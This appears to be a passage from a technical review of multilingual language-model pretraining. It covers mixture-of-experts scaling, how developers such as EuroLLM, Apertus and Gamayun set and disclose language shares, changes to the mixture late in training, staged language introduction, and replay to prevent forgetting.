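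When memory is the limit, having more languages is a reason to use more experts. With room for 400 million stored parameters, a developer could choose 93 million active parameters and 16 experts, or 190 million and 4 experts. The 16-expert model is better in short training runs and the 4-expert model in long ones. The 4-expert model became better at 1.7 × 10^18 operations with 12 languages, and at 2.75 × 10^18 with 200 languages. At 2 × 10^18 operations, the 4-expert model was therefore the better choice for 12 languages and the 16-expert model for 200.

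### Preserving the average or every language

A developer who adds languages to a model may promise that the existing ones will not suffer, but that promise can mean several things. Dag and colleagues calculated what it would take to expand a model with 190 million active parameters and 32 experts from 50 languages to 200.

| Goal for the original 50 languages | Compute, relative to the 50-language model |
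|---|---|
| Same number of training tokens | 1.75 times |
| Same average loss | 1.92 times |
| No language with a higher loss | 2.32 times |

At 1.92 times the compute, the average had recovered, but only 18 of the 50 languages did at least as well as before. The other 32, which included both high- and low-resource languages, did worse. Gains in some languages offset losses in others, which an objective with equal importance weights allows. Preventing losses in every language took 21% more compute than restoring the average.

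The figure of 2.32 comes from a model that met the goal, but a lower figure might also be enough. The sampling exponent stayed at 0.3 throughout, so languages that had already recovered kept receiving extra tokens. Moving some of those tokens to the languages still behind would probably protect all 50 at a figure below 2.32.

The number of languages grew fourfold here, but compute grew by far less than the factor of 3.84 that the equal-loss rule gives. Longpre and colleagues give every language an equal share and want the new languages to do as well as the old. Dag and colleagues try only to preserve performance on the old languages, and the 150 new ones have small corpora and therefore small shares. English, for example, falls from 9.9% of the tokens to 5.7%, whereas equal shares would cut every original language to a quarter of its former share.

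### Benchmarks and larger models

The benefit of experts for long language lists is clear in the loss but much less clear in benchmark scores. Using 32 experts cut the loss added by going to 200 languages by 20% to 62% on two collections of translated text, this time with equal total tokens. Experts also helped more with 200 languages than with 12 on a grammar test, but less with 200 on HellaSwag and on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending to a story. Many of the models were too weak for the harder tests to be informative. The 200-language models scored about 26% on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers, where guessing gives 25%.

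The evidence for larger models is incomplete. Longpre and colleagues trained dense models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they based their law for the number of languages on equal-share mixtures of at most 50 languages. Dag and colleagues trained one larger model, with 1.15 billion active parameters, on 200 languages. They didn't train a matching model on 12 languages, so they couldn't test whether the penalty stays small at that size. Their law is too inaccurate to estimate it, because its typical error on that model was 0.173, more than twice the whole penalty in the dense models.

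Developers have released multilingual mixture-of-experts models, including the open ones described in *Marco-MoE* (2026). To measure the penalty from adding languages at such scales, a developer would need to train a second model on fewer languages, with the same number of tokens per language. It is also not known whether using hundreds of experts, or activating several per token, would reduce the penalty further.

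As training runs get longer, repetition may become a more serious limit than capacity, because adding experts gives a model room for another language but doesn't add text in that language. The larger model trained on 68.7 billion tokens and went through the text more than four times in 137 of its 200 languages. When Dag and colleagues predicted its losses without a discount for repetition, those 137 languages accounted for 95% of the squared error.

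## Published mixtures and changes of mixture during training

Most developers of large models do not publish their language mixtures. Those who do usually set the English share by judgement and divide the rest among the other languages according to how much text is available in each. Many also change the mixture during training, and they disagree about whether the English share should rise or fall towards the end.

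### Which developers publish their shares

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models and groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The documentation gave the size of the training data in enough detail for 37 of them, but gave its composition by language for only two. One was Meta's Llama 2, but the later Llama 3.1 did not earn credit on this criterion. None of the 14 models with open data and code met it either, although outsiders could in principle measure each language's share of those corpora themselves.

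OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no language shares for their leading closed models. Developers that release a model's weights don't always publish the shares either. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the developers of Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Cohere's Aya Expanse disclosed no mixture proportions. Google said only that it had used ablations, trial runs that change one ingredient at a time. Alibaba said that an earlier Qwen model had helped to balance subject areas.

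*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tries to estimate undisclosed mixtures by having models generate random text and counting how often each language appears. The researchers checked the method by comparing its ranking of Llama 2's languages with the ranking Meta had published. This tested only the order of the languages, and only for one model, so the estimated percentages could still be quite inaccurate.

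### Published shares and the reasons for them

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives one figure for all languages other than English. *EuroLLM* (Martins, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) and *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) give more detail. Both come from the EuroLLM project, which covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Swiss model, also gives more detail, as do the developers of Gamayun.

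| Model | Year | Languages | English share | Basis for the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Up to 176 | Not stated; all other languages 8% | Trial mixtures and benchmarks |
| EuroLLM-1.7B and EuroLLM-9B | 2024 | 35 | 50%, later 32.5% | English by judgement, the rest by available text |
| Apertus | 2025 | 1,811 besides English | 54% to 58% | Natural distribution after filtering |
| Gamayun | 2025 | 12 | 37%, later about 70% | Natural distribution, then more English |

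The English share for Apertus is calculated from its published token counts, on the assumption that each dataset was sampled in proportion to its size.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the mixtures contain very different amounts of code and mathematics. Code and mathematics make up 42% of Llama 3's mixture. If none of that is multilingual text, languages other than English make up 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or about 14% of ordinary text. That is still far below their share in Apertus, which is around 40%.

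Hernández-Cano and colleagues name BLOOM (an open model from 2022), Aya and Qwen3 as exceptions to the habit of training on one language or a few large ones, but each covers only about a tenth as many languages as Apertus.

Martins and colleagues gave English half of the data in EuroLLM's first training phase because most web text and most high-quality text is in English. Code and mathematics got 5%, and the other 34 languages shared 45% according to how much text was left after filtering. Gamayun's developers chose its 12 languages based on business priorities and available data.

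The Apertus team kept every language in FineWeb2 at its natural frequency. They had good filters for text quality in only the 20 largest languages, and for most of the run they kept the best third of the text in those languages. To preserve the proportions, they cut each of the remaining languages to a random third, and later to a random tenth.

This underuses the text available in the smallest languages. The published token counts and stage lengths imply that a small language contributed only about half as many training tokens as its full corpus contains, in Apertus's run of 15 trillion tokens. The team could have repeated this text instead, since training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Four full passes over the languages ranked 101st to 400th by size would have taken roughly 0.5% of the run, assuming the natural proportions that Foroutan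 and colleagues used.

The mixture in *MrBERT* has 26.7 billion tokens of Catalan and 16.5 billion of Finnish, although HPLT 3.0 has more than three times as much Finnish as Catalan. Either the developers deliberately favoured Catalan or they had better sources for it. *EuroBERT* (2025), which describes another encoder, lists the training data by source. English web text makes up 41% of the 4.8 trillion tokens.

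### How much the scaling laws influence practice

None of these developers reports calculating its language shares from a fitted multilingual scaling law. Meta came closest when it chose the Llama 3 mixture. Its researchers trained several small models on a candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would perform, and repeated this with other candidates. They then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested that model on benchmarks. They set the amount of multilingual text by balancing English results against results in other languages. According to Longpre and colleagues, the Llama 3 report is the only one from a proprietary laboratory that discusses multilingual scaling laws, and it does so briefly.

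The EuroLLM team did fit scaling laws, but for questions other than how to divide the data among languages. They adapted the translation law of Fernandes and colleagues, replacing the share of a language with the share of parallel text. They trained models of 100 to 341 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, with parallel text making up 0%, 25% or 37.5% of the data in each language except English. Adding parallel text improved the models' predictions of held-out parallel text without worsening those of web pages or Wikipedia, and going from 25% to 37.5% added little. They chose 20%. Based on a similar experiment, they also decided to repeat Wikipedia.

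According to the earlier EuroLLM report, the division among languages followed the available data. The later report on EuroLLM-9B credits "careful scaling laws" for its data mixes, but that is true only of the parallel text and the repetition.

Some researchers copy a language's share from an earlier model. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), on tokenizers for Southeast Asian languages, sets the sampling temperature to 1.21 so that English makes up 89.7% of the training text, the same share as in Llama 2.

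Developers therefore still base language shares mainly on corpus size, and make many of the remaining choices by trial and error. This is partly because CLIMB, ATLAS and ShapleyLaw appeared only in 2025 and 2026. Developers who serve a few large languages may also gain little from a precise calculation, because the total loss changes slowly near the best mixture. There is a stronger case for using a fitted law for small languages, but the existing laws have rarely been tested at the very small shares those languages get.

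### Changing the mixture late in training

Towards the end of a run, developers usually lower the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. This phase is called annealing or cooldown. Many developers save their best text for this phase because they have too little to fill the whole run. The table shows the mixture by phase in two models, with the Apertus shares calculated as before.

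| Phase | Tokens | English | Other languages | Code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B, phase 1 | 3.6 trillion | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| EuroLLM-9B, phase 2 | 400 billion | 32.5% | 60.5% | 7% |
| EuroLLM-9B, phase 3 | 40 billion | 32.5% | 44.5% | 23% |
| Apertus 70B, stage 1 | 5 trillion | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Apertus 70B, stage 3 | 3 trillion | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Apertus 70B, stage 5 | 1.5 trillion | 54% | 35% | 11% |

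Models differ in how their language mixture changes during training. EuroLLM sharply reduced its share of English near the end, while Gamayun nearly doubled its share. Apertus kept its English share almost level and made room for code and mathematics by reducing the other languages. Meta raised the non-English share of Llama 3's data during training to improve the model's multilingual results.

Changes to the mixture late in training barely alter the overall composition. English still made up about 48% of all the tokens in EuroLLM-9B's training, even though its share fell to 32.5% late in training. Any large effect of that cut would therefore be due to its timing.

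To choose the mixture for the second phase, Martins and colleagues tried three versions on their 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 80 billion tokens each:

- 48% English and 7% code and mathematics
- 40% English and 15% code and mathematics
- 32.5% English and 7% code and mathematics, with the difference going to the other languages

The last version did slightly worse on a set of science questions but better on HellaSwag and clearly better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Each score was an average over 11 European languages, so English counted for only one eleventh of it.

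*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* compares a model trained in two stages with one whose training data was more than 70% English from the start. During the first stage, the English-heavy model scored higher on English benchmarks and lower on multilingual ones. After switching to about 70% English in the second stage, the two-stage model caught up on the English benchmarks and still scored higher on the multilingual ones.

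The multilingual lead is unsurprising because that model had trained on more text in other languages. It is more interesting that the model caught up in English with less English text. The developers credit the balanced first stage, which they think aligned the languages' representations so that later English text helped all of them. But the switch also cut the share of lower-quality web text, taken from the mT5 corpus, from 64% to 16%. Putting the best text last may have mattered as much as balancing the languages, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

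The Apertus trials also suggest that adding English text late in training helps, at least if the text is of high quality. The team took a partly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and finished training it on 100 billion tokens of different mixtures. In six of these, a high-quality English dataset made up 30% of the tokens and the original mixture made up the other 70%, which reduced the share of other languages from about 41% to 29%. All six scored slightly higher on multilingual benchmarks than the unchanged mixture. The best, which added educational web pages, raised the English average from 45.2% to 46.2% and the multilingual average from 44.3% to 44.6%.

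These gains are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that languages other than English need a larger share at the end of training. The EuroLLM trials supported that idea. The two teams tested different amounts and kinds of English text, so the quality of the late data may explain the different results better than its language does. None of the Apertus trials varied how the non-English text was divided among languages.

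For the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM model, the developers used their quality scores only to select text for the last two phases. For its 22-billion-parameter successor, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), they sorted all the multilingual web text into three quality tiers and used the best tiers last. They moved the best pages from the original English web collection into the first phase and used a newer English collection for the later phases.

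### Introducing languages in stages

A more radical schedule leaves some languages out at first. The hope is that a model with a firm grasp of one language will learn the others with less interference. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-parameter models and four schedules:

| Schedule | First quarter | Second quarter | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | All languages | All languages | All languages |
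| English first | English | All languages | All languages |
| English, then pivots | English | English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian | All languages |
| Pivots first | English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian | All languages | All languages |

The average loss in the remaining languages followed different paths but ended at about the same level under all four schedules. Arabic, Chinese and Russian had an early advantage in the schedules that favoured them, then lost it. English finished with a lower loss when it came first, because the model had trained on more English. For example, if English makes up 40% of the full mixture, using only English for the first quarter of training raises its share of the whole run to 55%. Foroutan and colleagues found that the number of English tokens predicted the English loss well without taking the order into account.

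By the same reasoning, the result for the other languages is better than it looks. If the runs were equally long, the languages that joined at the halfway point had half as many tokens as under the all-at-once schedule. Under the Chinchilla law with β = 0.3, this should have made the data term of their loss 23% larger. Their loss still ended up similar, which suggests that the earlier training in large languages, or the later position of their own text, made up for much of the difference. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the schedule does not reduce interference, but their design is not well suited to testing this because it changed the order and the amounts together.

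*Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, October 2026) compares two training schedules that use the same amount of text in each language. The models had 110 million parameters and were trained on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia, with between 50% and 90% of the text in one language. Under the mixed schedule, the model trained on all three languages throughout. Under the staged schedule, it trained first on the main language alone and then on equal amounts of all three. Each text appeared the same number of times under both schedules.

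Mixed training had the higher average score in all 15 comparisons, and the gap tended to be larger when one language dominated. The averages with 80% English are shown below. The English scores are calculated from the other figures.

| Schedule | English | Dutch | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 48.5 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| Staged | 48.7 | 40.8 | 40.2 | 43.2 |

Performance was worse only in Dutch and Chinese, which were added in the second stage. Hwang and colleagues think the long first stage made the model too specialised in English. The learning rate may also have contributed. The second stage continued the first stage's schedule, so if the rate had already dropped, the model would have learned Dutch and Chinese more slowly. Each model was trained only once, though chance is unlikely to produce the same result 15 times out of 15.

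They also found that an unequal mixture did best. A model with 60% Dutch averaged 46.7, compared with 46.2 for equal shares. But they compared 15 unequal mixtures with only one equal mixture, so the best of the 15 had a good chance of coming out ahead by luck.

Neither experiment supports introducing some languages later in training. A staged schedule at best matched ordinary mixing in languages other than English, and it did worse in the better-controlled comparison.

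### A new model or further training

A developer who mainly wants one language can also continue training a finished multilingual model on that language. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch, using 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. For the continued training, they started from their 420-language UniMax model.

Further training gave a lower loss at first, because the existing model had already been trained on some text in the language. Training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, so further training is the better choice for budgets below that range. Longpre and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the differences between languages. English models trained from scratch improved fastest, even though English had the largest share of the UniMax mixture, which should have given the existing model a bigger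 head start in English.

They also fitted a formula for how the crossover depends on model size, but their paper prints two values for its constant, one nine times the other. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the smaller value puts the crossover at about 206 billion tokens and the larger at 1.9 trillion. The smaller is probably right, because its result falls inside the measured range. Both values imply that doubling the model's size raises the number of tokens at the crossover by about 57%, so further training should stay ahead for longer in larger models.

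Most languages have too little text to reach the crossover without repetition. HPLT 3.0 has 126 billion tokens of Czech, less than the bottom of the range, and its 3.2 billion tokens of Basque would have to be repeated 45 times to reach it. The formula for model size does not account for repetition. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the existing model, which is reasonable if someone else has released it. A developer who has to train that model first must process another trillion tokens, though the same model can then serve as a starting point for many languages.

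Loss may not be the only consideration. Gamayun's developers accept that adapting an existing model is the cheaper way to get good Russian results, but they trained from scratch partly because they argue that adapted models lack deep knowledge of local culture. Their report cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it by adapting a model.

### Replaying the old languages

Longpre and colleagues measured only the language they were training on. A developer who wants to add a language and keep the others also has to prevent forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it learned earlier as it trains on other text. Developers usually do this through replay, keeping some of the old text in the new mixture. Pfeiffer and colleagues instead avoided forgetting by freezing the old parameters when they added languages to X-MOD.

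Foroutan and colleagues trained models by adding languages in stages. The loss in the earlier languages rose each time new ones joined, then recovered as training continued. All the earlier languages stayed in the mixture, so the runs show that forgetting can be temporary when training continues on the earlier languages (replay), but they don't establish the minimum amount of replay needed.

Three other experiments roughly indicate how large a share of the training data is enough to maintain performance. In Gamayun's second stage, the non-English share of tokens fell from about 63% to 30%, and the model kept its multilingual lead. In the Apertus trials, the model maintained its performance in non-English languages when they made up about 29% of the data. In the staged runs of Hwang and colleagues, English fell from all of the text to a third of it, and the English score was no lower than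 under mixed training.

A replay share of around 30% thus seems safe, but it may be far more than necessary, since none of these teams tried 5% or 10%. Two of the three experiments moved towards English, which tends to help other languages, so replacing English with a distant language might require more replay.

The replayed text also needs its own language mixture. If a developer adds Basque to a model with a hundred languages and draws the replayed text in natural proportions, English could make up more than half of it, and the smallest old languages would get almost none. Average performance across the old languages could look stable while the model got worse at the smallest ones. Raising their shares means repeating text the model has probably already trained on several times, so the developer should also count the passes from the first run.
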